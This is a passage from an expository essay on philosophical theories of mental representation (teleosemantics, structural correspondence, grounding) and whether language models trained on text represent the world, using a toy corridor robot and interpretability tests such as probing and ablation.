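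Ruth Millikan instead asked what the system does with the state. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving saves them only if there is danger nearby, so on Millikan's theory the splash represents danger at that place and time. This holds even if many splashes are false alarms, because the theory requires only that splashes coincided with danger often enough in the past for diving to be worthwhile.

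The best-known case is the frog. When a small, dark, moving thing passes, a state in the frog's visual system makes its tongue dart out. The tongue mechanism's function is to get food, and in the past it succeeded when there was food where the tongue went. So on Millikan's account, the state represents frog food at that place, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. The account also explains why the state represents the distal food rather than a proximal stimulus, since neither the light from a fly nor the image on the retina would feed a frog.

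Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small dark things if, where frogs evolved, all the small dark things were flies. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains, because "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success about equally well, and suggests that the state represents something "flyish". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, however, describes this sort of indeterminacy as a leading reason for suspecting that the whole project may fail.

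Shea's theory also covers learning, which makes it easier to apply to a trained network. Roughly, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system reliably reaches it from different starting points, and does so partly because it reached that outcome in the past. Past outcomes can have this effect through natural selection, through feedback during learning, or by keeping the system going. A state's content is then the correlation that most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. One of Shea's examples is a machine that moves along a line to a power source, and the corridor robot would be a version of it if we added a charging dock.

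Suppose the dock is at 7 metres. During training, with the lamp off, the engineers strengthen the network's connections whenever the robot stops at the dock. The trained network subtracts *z* from a fixed number, 7, and drives the robot until the difference is zero. The robot docks because *z* matches its position. That *z* also matches the light matters only because the light matched the position during training. So *z* is about position, and at 4 metres with the lamp on it is wrong by 1.5 metres. Because of this error, the robot stops at 5.5 metres, where *z* reaches 7, and gets no charge.

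Suppose instead that the robot has no dock but has a solar panel that charges best when the sensor reads 14. If the engineers reward charging, the network may learn the same weights from the same journeys. The robot now succeeds because *z* matches half the light reading, and when it stops at 5.5 metres with the lamp on, where the sensor reads 14, it is in the right place. Its state is about light and contains no error. Engineers could get this result by accident. If their training program checked for a dock by testing whether the sensor read 14, they would have rewarded the robot for finding a light level, even if they called that finding the dock.

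The same approach lets us identify which of several numbers is wrong. Suppose the dock is still the goal, the lamp is off, and someone moves the dock to 8 metres. The robot stops at 7 metres and gets no charge. On Shea's account, *z* stands for the robot's position, the fixed 7 for the dock's position, and the difference between them for the remaining distance. So *z* is correct, the fixed number is wrong, and the difference is wrong because the network computed it from the fixed number.

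One worry about function theories is that a false representation might be more useful than a true one. Christopher Peacocke imagined a creature that takes a predator 30 feet away to be only 20 feet away, runs faster as a result, and does better for it. Similarly, suppose a robot rolls half a metre after braking, so training pushes *z* to half a metre more than the true position. We could say that *z* overestimates where the robot is, or that it correctly represents where the robot will come to rest. If docking is the only use of *z*, a function theory supports the second description. If another part of the network uses *z* to report the robot's present position to a person, the half metre starts to look like an error. Shea doubts that cases like Peacocke's occur in simple systems.

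Function theories can also assign states contents that seem too remote. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus, in which a mutation produces a state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. They survive because the hilltop is free of predators, so a theory like Millikan's implies that their state is about the absence of predators, though they might not recognise a predator if they met one. Pietroski thought the state was obviously about red. Shea accepts the surprising answer for creatures as simple as the robot, and suggests that we resist it because we imagine the kimus consciously enjoying the colour.

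### A system with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy, Swampman, walks, talks and asks for coffee. But no process of selection or learning produced him, so if content depends on history, none of his internal states is about anything. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject function theories. Landau and Keren point out that a theory that relied on evolution alone would also have difficulty with language models, which did not evolve.

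Shea argues that the conclusion is correct for simple systems. An earthquake in an engineer's workshop might throw together a machine that always drives to one spot on the bench, until a random jolt changes a number inside it and it always drives to another spot. Shea thinks there is no answer to whether the machine is now failing or succeeding at something else, because nothing about it makes either outcome a success. If there had been a power source at the first spot, and the machine had recharged there a few times before the jolt, those visits would partly explain why it is still running. Driving to the other spot would then count as a failure.

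Including a system's history in the theory lets us count some of what it reliably does as failure. For example, a guided missile that misrepresents its own location may reliably land a kilometre north of its target. We can call this a miss, whereas we would have to call it a success if we counted whatever a system reliably does as its success.

The history can also be short. Older versions of teleosemantics relied on evolution, so a swamp creature would never represent anything, even after a lifetime of learning, whereas on Shea's version it begins to do so soon after it starts getting feedback. Shea also limits the claim to fairly simple states, and allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the first moment for some other reason. This makes the conclusion much easier to accept, but it leaves those conscious thoughts, the case that troubled people most, without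 a theory.

The consequence for reading a network is considerable. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights that another robot learned by training. The two robots give the same *z* at every position, but on Shea's view only the trained robot's *z* is about position, at least until the other has docked a few times. The dock and solar panel robots may also match weight for weight. A researcher who had complete access to the weights and activations, but no record of what happened in training or use, could not discover what *z* was about. (A deliberate copy of a trained network is not a swamp robot, because it exists partly as a result of the original's successes.)

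### A shared pattern of relations

A road map carries little information about any single town, but it shows where towns are relative to each other. If one point is 6.5 centimetres to the right of another, the map represents the first town as 65 kilometres east of the second. Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and more recently Paweł Gładziejewski, have argued that internal states can represent in a similar way, through structural correspondence.

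In Shea's definition, a structural correspondence pairs each internal state with a thing in the world so that a relation *V* holds between two internal states exactly when a relation *H* holds between the things paired with them. *V* and *H* can be different kinds of relation. A standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with "place cells", each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, so activation between cells corresponds to nearness between places, even though the cells are not laid out in the brain like a map. Before a rat sets off, its place cells sometimes fire in the order of the route it is about to take. The evidence suggests that rats plan routes this way, and if a rat chooses the shortest firing sequence, it gets a short path.

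The corridor robot's states have a structure too. With the lamp off, its states at 4 and 9 metres are 4 and 9. With the lamp on, they are 5.5 and 10.5, which are still 5 apart. The lamp adds 1.5 to every state, so every position is wrong but the distances between them are preserved. If the robot's task were to move three metres, it could subtract its earlier *z* from its later one, and the extra 1.5 would cancel. To find the dock, it also needs at least one state to be matched to the right place. According to Shea, the correlation between each cell and its spot supplies this match in the rat, while the structure supplies the relations between spots.

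Structure alone also doesn't determine whether *z* is about position or light. The light readings for 4 and 9 metres are 8 and 18, so distances between readings are twice the distances between states. The pattern of relations in *z* therefore fits the light as well as it fits the corridor.

Mappings of this sort are also easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces this worry back at least to the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that if we know only that some relation with a given structure holds among things, we know hardly more than how many things there are.

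Four internal states, 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be made to mirror the dominance ranking of four monkeys, A, B, C and D, where A is the most dominant and D the least. We can pair them in any way, say 1 with C, 2 with A, 3 with D and 4 with B, and then define a relation on the numbers that holds from 2 to 4, 1 and 3, from 4 to 1 and 3, and from 1 to 3. This relation matches the monkeys' ranking perfectly because we copied it from the ranking, and we could have done the same for any four things. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns and rivers of India, yet it was a huge undertaking to carry out the Survey of India, which produced a correspondence that people could use.

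### Correspondences that do some work

The usual fix is to require that the system exploit the correspondence. Williams asks whether models trained only on text can represent anything beyond text, and uses Shea's account to divide this requirement into two questions.

One question is whether the relation between the internal states affects later processing. Shea gave the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. These differences might mirror a relation among nearby objects under some pairing of a person's neurons with those objects. But no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the colours represent nothing. The made-up relation on the numbers 1 to 4 also represents nothing, because no part of the robot responds to it.

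The other question is whether the correspondence is relevant to success. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its own activity patterns. But the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches anything, so the match explains none of its success.

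Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, state the requirement as a causal claim. If a system exploits a structural similarity, reducing the similarity should make the system less successful, and increasing it should make the system more successful. They expect this to hold only within a range, because a map that reproduced every detail of the territory would be too cumbersome to use.

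Two versions of the docking robot start at 3.5 metres and aim for the dock at 7. One keeps updating *z* as it drives and stops when *z* reaches 7. The other takes a single reading, subtracts *z* from 7, and drives that distance. If an engineer replaces *z* with *p*²/7, the change stretches some distances and shrinks others but still gives 7 at the dock.

| Internal state | Updating robot stops at | Single-reading robot stops at |
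|---|---|---|
| *p* (lamp off) | 7 metres | 7 metres |
| *p* + 1.5 (lamp on) | 5.5 metres | 5.5 metres |
| *p*²/7 (warped scale) | 7 metres | 8.75 metres |

With the warped scale, the single-reading robot's state at 3.5 metres is 1.75, so it drives 5.25 metres and overshoots the dock by 1.75 metres. The updating robot still docks, because it needs only a state that rises along the corridor and reaches 7 in the right place. Before the engineer warped the scale, the two robots had the same internal states, which corresponded perfectly to the corridor, but only the single-reading robot used the distances. A researcher could not have discovered this difference by comparing *z* with a floor plan.

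The lamp leaves every distance intact, but both robots still miss the dock. To explain why these are misses, we have to mention the dock and that the engineers rewarded docking. The repaired theory of structure therefore needs something like a theory of function to define success. Function also helps determine whether the robots' states are about the corridor or the light. Williams notes that a system's states can correspond to one structure merely because that structure corresponds to another, and that only the correspondence that explains success can give the states their content. For docking, that is the correspondence with positions.

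### Are these just detectors?

William Ramsey, a philosopher who doubts that much of neuroscience involves representations, asked what a state has to do inside a system to count as a representation. He called this the job description challenge. Many proposed representations are only detectors, or "receptors", which reliably respond to some condition and pass the effect on. In a thermostat, for example, a strip of two metals bends as the room warms and switches off the furnace. We can explain this completely without saying that the strip represents the temperature. Facchin adds the example of a gun's firing pin. Its position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include it for that reason, but hardly anyone would call it a representation. Ramsey thought that internal maps and models, unlike detectors, could meet the challenge.

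Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that once both ideas are spelled out, anything that qualifies as a structural representation also qualifies as a detector, and the reverse. The thermostat makes this plausible. Its strip bends more the warmer it gets, so the order of the bends mirrors the order of the temperatures, and that is why the furnace goes off at the right time. Morgan also finds structural representations in plants, and concludes that they may be real representations but are not especially mental. On this view, people think otherwise because they confuse structural representations with the mental models we use when we remember or imagine.

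Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that structural representations still differ from detectors in two ways. First, the similarity itself affects how well a system with a structural representation does, whereas a detector needs only a reliable link between a condition and a response. Second, a detector only reacts, while a system with an internal model is partly under its own control, like a rat that mentally rehearses a route before it moves. The docking robots fit the first point fairly well. Warping the distances ruins the performance of the robot that calculates how far to go, but makes no difference to the updating robot, which works much like a thermostat.

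Shea gives further reasons for distinguishing structure from correlation. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could define a relation on the calls that matches how high off the ground these predators usually are, but no monkey responds to that relation, and each call works on its own. In contrast, a new cell added to a network of place cells would stand for a place because of its connections to the other cells, even if it had never responded to any location. A detector that had never detected anything could not get its content from such connections.

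Writing after Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, Facchin argued that some detectors satisfy even Gładziejewski's account of structural representation, then the most demanding available. Facchin draws the opposite lesson from Morgan's, which is that since detectors are not representations, satisfying the account cannot be enough to make something a representation. Artiga (2026) also argues that, however we interpret structural representation, it is unclear whether the idea can play the role that recent theories give it.

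Part of this dispute is about where to apply the word "representation". Whatever we call *z*, the single-reading robot still overshoots by 1.75 metres when an engineer warps its scale, and both robots still stop 1.5 metres short when the lamp is on. The word affects only how we describe these failures. A thermostat above a radiator switches the furnace off too soon, and we can explain this by the heat at the strip without saying that the thermostat was mistaken about the room. If Facchin is right, we should describe the robot in the same way.

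## Can a model trained only on text represent more than text?

The corridor robot has a light sensor, but the observation function of a language model trained only on text depends on what other people notice and write. For example, someone sees a coconut fall, forms a belief about it, decides to mention it and types a sentence. Someone else collects the sentence, and the model receives it as tokens.

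This link to the world is much looser than a camera's. A camera on a beach records a coconut only when one is in view, but people write about coconuts that are far away, already eaten or imaginary. They also favour what is unusual or makes a good phrase, so black sheep are more common in English prose than in real flocks. Writing still keeps some of the pattern of what it describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for closely related things near each other.

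Text carries information about the world, but it is less clear whether a network trained on text can have internal states about coconuts, or only about the word "coconut".

### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at detecting patterns, and it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders with the kind of reply the other would have sent. The octopus has no way to connect the signals for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller concluded that it doesn't understand its messages, and that the same is true of a language model trained only on text.

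Bender and Koller also expected that the islander could expose the octopus by describing a new coconut catapult and asking for suggestions, because the octopus would have nothing useful to offer. Current language models can discuss coconut catapults at length, so this test no longer distinguishes them from people. But the argument about content does not depend on the test, because a system might give good advice even if none of its internal states were about coconuts.

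According to Williams, the argument is strongest if a state can be about something in the world only through causal or informational links to it. The argument also has to exclude indirect links, since the octopus has many of them. For example, the islanders sent many of their signals because they had seen coconuts. A reviewer suggested to Williams that a model's states might correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. Williams did not try to settle the matter, but saw a serious obstacle: people often use words when the things they refer to are not nearby.

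*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews philosophers' arguments that a model's words can inherit their reference. Saul Kripke held that we can refer to a person we know almost nothing about because our use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to when someone gave that person the name. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can meet this requirement and whether it needs to.

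Even if this argument works, it applies only to the words a model produces. Showing that the model's internal states represent what those words are about would take a separate argument. A photocopy of a letter about Warsaw is also about Warsaw, but no state of the photocopier represents the city.

### Colours and colour words

Structural correspondence might give a model trained only on text a way to represent more than text. Researchers have found that when language models process the names of similar colours, their internal states are somewhat similar too. This match could arise without any contact with colour, so it may not mean that the models represent colours. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we count how often each of three words appears near "blood" and near "sea" per thousand uses.

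| Colour word | Near "blood" | Near "sea" |
|---|---|---|
| crimson | 60 | 2 |
| scarlet | 50 | 4 |
| navy | 1 | 40 |

If a network's state for each word is its pair of counts, the states for "crimson" and "scarlet" are about 10 units apart, while those for "crimson" and "navy" are about 70 apart. The two reds are close together and the dark blue is far from both, which matches how similar the colours look. The network has stored only facts about words, but those facts reflect the colours because people use these words to describe coloured things.

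Williams therefore warns that a model's internal states may match the world only as a side effect of matching text. The problem is the same as the corridor robot's, with word statistics in place of light and colours in place of position. To tell which one the states match, we need cases in which the text and the world differ.

### When the capital moves

Williams gives a hypothetical example. A language model answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Poland then officially moves its capital to Kraków, but nobody retrains the model, and the news spreads slowly, so for a while most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw.

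| Situation | "Warsaw" as a statement of fact | "Warsaw" as a prediction of what people write |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | right | right |
| After the move, before the news spreads | wrong | right |
| After people start writing "Kraków" | wrong | wrong |

The model gives the same answer throughout, and its weights never change. While the news is spreading, the answer is a mistake if the model's task is to state facts, but a success if its task is to predict text.

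Rather than the city itself or only the words about it, the model might represent what people believe about the capital. Beliefs are part of the world beyond text, and during the delay "Warsaw" correctly reflects what most people believe. The network that learned the sentiment of Amazon reviews may have been in a similar position. To predict what reviewers would write, it needed to track how they felt about a product, whether or not the product was any good. A model trained on text might therefore represent more than the text by representing the people who wrote it, without representing what they wrote about.

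### What the training rewarded

Williams uses Shea's theory to identify a model's task, which depends on the outcomes that led training to keep the model's current behavior. Developers train most chatbots in two stages, and Williams thinks the stages imply different tasks.

In pre-training, the model learns only to predict the next token of existing texts. If a text contains a falsehood, the model does better by predicting it. True continuations are often probable, but this training rewards only their probability. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, but they also accept that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. A model with no other training has made no mistake when it outputs "Warsaw" during the delay.

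Developers then usually fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular purpose. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. If the raters prefer honest answers, the truth of past answers is part of why the model now answers as it does. Williams concludes that a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" is an error.

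But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A rater who hadn't heard about the move would mark "Kraków" wrong. Like the engineers who checked for a dock by testing whether the light sensor read 14, developers who rely on such raters may be rewarding agreement with the rater when they mean to reward truth. They can make this less likely by having raters look things up. Some tasks don't need raters. For example, developers can run a program the model has written to see if it works.

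Knowing a model's training task does not tell us what its internal states represent. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Williams gives the example of a prompt that suggests the writer is bad at geography. A model might first work out the correct capital and then choose a likely mistake, using a representation of the real world to predict a false sentence. It might also predict the same mistake from patterns among words alone.

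Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. It uses countries whose most often mentioned city is probably not the capital, such as Australia with Sydney or Nigeria with Lagos. Researchers could shift a model's internal states to match either the true capitals or the common pairings more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. Performance would be measured by text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and by the number of true answers for one fine-tuned on accuracy. If a closer match to the true capitals helped more, even with predicting text, it would be good evidence that the model was exploiting a correspondence with the world. The nearest existing study that Williams discusses varied only the match with real geography, so it could not compare the effects of the two changes.

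In the published version of the paper, Williams calls it a live empirical possibility that models trained on text represent the real world. He adds that establishing this requires carefully ruling out more modest accounts, such as that the models' states represent only the statistics of words.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar words, so the learner never connects the words to things. Older AI programs, which worked with symbols, seemed to have the same problem. Language models work with vectors, but training on text relates these vectors only to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this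 the vector grounding problem.

Their account is a form of teleosemantics, in which an internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. They think models easily meet the information requirement. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. In their view, a language model is one more link in the chain that passes such information along.

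The requirement about selection is harder to meet, and they suggest two routes. The simpler one is fine-tuning on standards such as factual accuracy. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers only on truthfulness, and training then makes the better answer of each pair more likely. Training preserves internal states that carry information about the facts because those states help produce true answers. Carrying that information can be their function even if they sometimes fail at it, so when a chatbot invents a fact, it may be misrepresenting the world as well as producing bad text.

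The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a minor stage of training, should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training produces most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a system can do is a separate question from whether its states represent anything. Simple animals have states that represent things, and a system could produce impressive text without having such states. Fine-tuning may add little to what a model can do, but it introduces a standard of success that depends on the world.

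They are more tentative about the other route, pre-training alone. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations to describe, so a network can predict text more efficiently if it keeps track of the situation. For instance, if there are 200 countries and 50 ways to say what a country's capital is, a network could memorise 10,000 sentences, or store 200 capitals and 50 sentence patterns.

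The saving is real, but the 200 stored items could as easily be pairs of words as facts about countries. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to certain domains, and their best example is a network trained on transcripts of a board game. A full list of moves determines where every piece is, so the board cannot change without the change appearing in the text from which the network works out the position. No amount of writing about Poland determines where its capital is in the same way.

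### Is the contact borrowed?

Harnad was not persuaded by an early version of their argument. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he replied that people can learn most words from other words, but only because they have learned some by recognising and handling the things themselves. He and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words learned in this way would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, and Harnad thinks this is because their own experience gives meaning to enough of the words.

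This weakens the uranium example. A person who has only read about uranium has handled metal and felt heat, and a text-only model has done neither. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that such a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people's contact with the world. But Harnad asks what it would take for words to mean something to the model, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a state can refer to something without the system understanding anything. Someone could accept Harnad's account of understanding and still think that one of a model's states is about uranium.

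Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the appeal to selection. A frog whose visual state misfires goes hungry itself, whereas a chatbot's false answer gets a low score from a person who compares it with their own beliefs. The rater has the contact with the world, and the model receives only a score for how good the text was. Cojocariu concludes that training selects for adequate language and that the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the rater.

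He illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use words differently, because "outside" now means a place where they would die and "heavy" applies to different things. The model still suggests that they step outside for fresh air. Its states will change only when someone trains it on what the settlers have written.

The example shows that the model does not detect changes in its surroundings, but this does not establish that its states are not about the world. An old street map that shows a collapsed bridge is wrong because it is still a map of that town. A settler who slept through the journey might also suggest a walk in the fresh air. If the settlers mention in a prompt that they live on Mars, a current model can take this into account without retraining. Cojocariu's point about raters is harder to answer, because the rater's judgement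 changes the weights, and the facts affect them only by influencing that judgement.

Some philosophers would reject this approach because they think content depends on social practice. Cojocariu cites Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that creatures without language respond to the world but have no states that could be true or false. They think such content arises only through shared linguistic practices. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies a related idea to what language models write. A person who tells a friend that Warsaw is the capital of Poland can be challenged, and must then defend the statement or withdraw it. According to Fenoglio, a language model takes on no such commitments, however capable it becomes, so its answers are right or wrong only by the standards of the people who use it.

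No experiment on a network could refute this, because no behaviour would count as evidence of taking part in the practice. Fenoglio says this is deliberate. If content does require such a practice, researchers should not say that an internal state represents Warsaw, only that it varies with certain facts and affects certain outputs. But it would still matter whether the state followed the government's location or what people wrote about it, because after the move only a state that followed the location would lead the model to give a traveller the right answer.

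### What a camera changes

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can refer to the world without a camera or a robot body, because text and the right training can be enough. They also argue that adding a camera or a body is not sufficient by itself.

One of their examples is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its training rewards only correct matches. In another system, SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps that a robot then carries out. The robot moves through a real kitchen, but its developers did not train the language model further on whether the steps worked, so the model's states have the same functions they had before it was connected to a robot. Cojocariu agrees that a camera is not enough, but he thinks the learner needs a history of successive encounters in which something was at stake for it.

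What a camera does do is shorten the chain. When someone takes a mug off a table, the image changes at once, whereas a sentence saying that the mug is on the table stays the same until somebody writes a new one. A model with a live camera can therefore register changes that nobody has reported, and it does not depend on an observer's beliefs. (This is less true of its training pictures, since people decided what to photograph and how to describe it.)

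The shorter chain still ends at a sensor. A state that responds to the mug also responds to the pixel pattern the mug produces, and a good photograph held in front of the camera could produce nearly the same pattern. So we have to choose between distal content (the mug) and proximal content (the pixel pattern), as we did for the corridor robot.

If content depends on function, what a model represents depends on what its training rewarded. For a network trained to match captions, a photograph of a mug fits the caption "a mug" as well as a real mug does. A robot trained to pick up mugs fails with the photograph because there is nothing to grasp. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are closer to the mug-grasping robot. Developers train them on images, instructions and movements together, and training probably keeps some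 of their internal states because they help the robot get the right result. Much depends on how the developers measure success. If they score only how closely the robot copies movements that a human operator recorded, a hand that closes just beside the mug may score almost as well as one that picks it up.

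## Testable criteria for representing the world

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent a mug rather than a pattern of pixels, but they agree more about what a representation has to do. It has to carry information about something, affect what the system does, and be capable of being wrong. Researchers have turned these requirements into tests they can run on a network without first choosing a theory of content.

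### Two routes to the same answer

Li and colleagues define a world model by comparing two routes from the world to a simplified description of it, one through the network and one that bypasses it.

```
input X ---f1---> internal states Z ---f2---> output Y
   ^                     |
   | α                   | g
   |                     v
world W ------φ------> model M
```

| Symbol | Robot vacuum cleaner | Corridor robot |
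|---|---|---|
| *W*, the world | the living room, with the robot in it | position *p* and lamp *b* |
| *α*, the observation function | the camera | the light sensor, 2*p* + 3*b* |
| *X*, the input | an image | the reading *x* |
| *f*1, the first part of the network | the early layers | halving the reading |
| *Z*, the internal states | the activations at one layer | *z* |
| *f*2, the rest of the network | the later layers | computing a motor command from *z* |
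| *Y*, the output | motor commands | a motor command |
| *M*, the model | positions on a simplified floor plan | positions in metres |
| *φ*, from world to model | marking the robot's real position on the plan | ignoring the lamp and giving *p* |
| *g*, from internal states to model | reading a position from the activations | leaving *z* as it is |

For the vacuum cleaner, one route is to look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan. The other is to let the camera take a picture, let the early layers turn it into activations, and read a position from those activations. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same point on the plan for every state of the room:

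*φ* = *g* ∘ *f*1 ∘ *α*

The circles mean we apply the functions from right to left. Mathematicians say a diagram "commutes" when its routes agree in this way.

Real networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They add that a network that satisfies the equation only approximately may be combining a world model with rules of thumb.

For the corridor robot, the route through the network gives

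*g*(*f*1(*α*(*p*, *b*))) = (2*p* + 3*b*)/2 = *p* + 1.5*b*

while *φ* gives *p*. The two agree everywhere with the lamp off and nowhere with it on. Changing *g* cannot repair this, because it would have to turn the same value of *z* into two different positions. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it holds only in part of the world, so the robot has a local model of position, for the corridor with the lamp off.

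### Why the maps have to be simple

Without further limits on *g* and *φ*, every network would contain a world model. For example, we could let *g* pick out the third decimal place of *z* and define *φ* as whatever digit the robot's situation produces there. The equation would then hold by definition, and we would learn nothing about the robot.

A complicated *g* causes a different problem. Suppose the early layers of the vacuum cleaner's network pass the camera image on almost unchanged, and *g* is a large image-recognition program. *g* might find the robot's position perfectly, but it would be computing the position itself, so its success would show only that the early layers had not destroyed the information in the image.

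Li and colleagues therefore require researchers to choose both maps from classes of simple functions specified in advance. For *g*, the class might contain only readings of single neurons, only linear functions (weighted sums of the activations), or only very small networks. Simplicity is harder to define for *φ*, because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. One option is to allow any description that people can readily understand and apply. For the network that tracked the sentiment of Amazon reviews, *φ* was the judgement of people who labelled the reviews.

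### Learned, emergent and causal

A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. The corridor robot fails this condition even with the lamp off, because position is *x*/2, a linear function of the sensor reading. If the light grew with the square of the distance instead, so that *x* = *p*², the network would have to take a square root to find the robot's position. No linear function of the reading would match the position along the whole corridor, so the same *z* would count as learned.

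Inputs often contain information about things they don't directly record. Suppose a network receives a series of readings of a pendulum's angle, and its internal states also match the pendulum's speed. The readings already give the approximate speed, which is the difference between two successive angles divided by the time between them. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found linear maps of real places in language models' internal states. But counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many facts about the world, so Li and colleagues think more work was needed to show that the models had learned these maps.

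A model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output. This excludes information that the task forces the network to produce anyway, such as sentiment in a network trained to label sentiment. Suppose the docking robot's motor command is 7 − *z*, so that the robot slows as it approaches the dock at 7 metres. Subtracting the command from 7 gives *z*, so the robot's model of position is not emergent. If the command were only "go" or "stop", nobody could recover the position from it, and the model would be emergent.

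Neither condition determines what a state is about. On a theory like Shea's, the docking robot's *z* is about position because of how it helps the robot dock, even though the sensor supplies the position almost ready-made. The conditions measure how much of a world model can be credited to the network, and many simple representations fail them.

A model is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output. The equation alone does not guarantee this. An internal state could hold a perfect floor plan in one half while the later layers use only the other half, so the equation would hold but the floor plan would have no effect. When researchers fixed the Amazon network's sentiment neuron at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive ones. The neuron did not determine every character, so the model was causal but incomplete. The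 docking robot's model is causally complete because *z* determines the whole motor command.

### Information, use and possible error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding develops similar tests from the philosophical literature. Her three criteria are that a network's internal states carry information about a property, that the network uses this information to perform its task, and that a state could misrepresent the property. She treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

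To test whether a system's states carry information about a property, researchers try a trained probe on new inputs. If the probe's prediction errors are small enough, the states must carry at least a certain amount of information about the property.

To test for use, researchers apply an intervention that Harding calls "ablate". They edit a state so that it carries less information about the property, without changing the other information it carries, and check whether the network performs worse. Its performance must also decline in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both percentages closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model uses this information, even if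 it made the model's predictions worse.

Harding's test for misrepresentation checks whether a model's error comes from representing something wrongly. Suppose BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the model's internal state to represent "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving everything else alone. Harding calls this intervention "correct". If the model then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, this supports the researcher's explanation. The test applies only after a probe has found information about nouns and verbs in the internal state, because a state without that information would not be misrepresenting anything.

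We can try the same test on the version of the corridor robot that takes one reading and then drives 7 − *z* metres. It starts at 4 metres with the lamp on, and an engineer changes *z* from 5.5 to 4, the true position.

| Internal state | Robot stops at | Light reading there | Task: reach the dock at 7 metres | Task: find a light reading of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (as computed) | 5.5 metres | 14 | fails | succeeds |
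| 4 (edited) | 7 metres | 17 | succeeds | fails |

If the robot's task is to dock, the edit helps and *z* was misrepresenting position. If its task is to charge a solar panel that needs a reading of 14, the same edit makes a successful robot fail. We cannot determine from the experiment which task the robot has. In Harding's framework, the researcher specifies the task, which lets Harding avoid the dispute over whether a model's states are about anything beyond text.

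It is also impossible here to leave everything else unchanged, because *z* is a single number, and any edit that changes what it indicates about position also changes what it indicates about light. In a large network, researchers can train probes for other properties and check that an edit leaves the probes' predictions roughly unchanged. Harding accepts that researchers sometimes cannot separate two properties, and that it may then be indeterminate which one the states represent.

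### Why information measures miss errors

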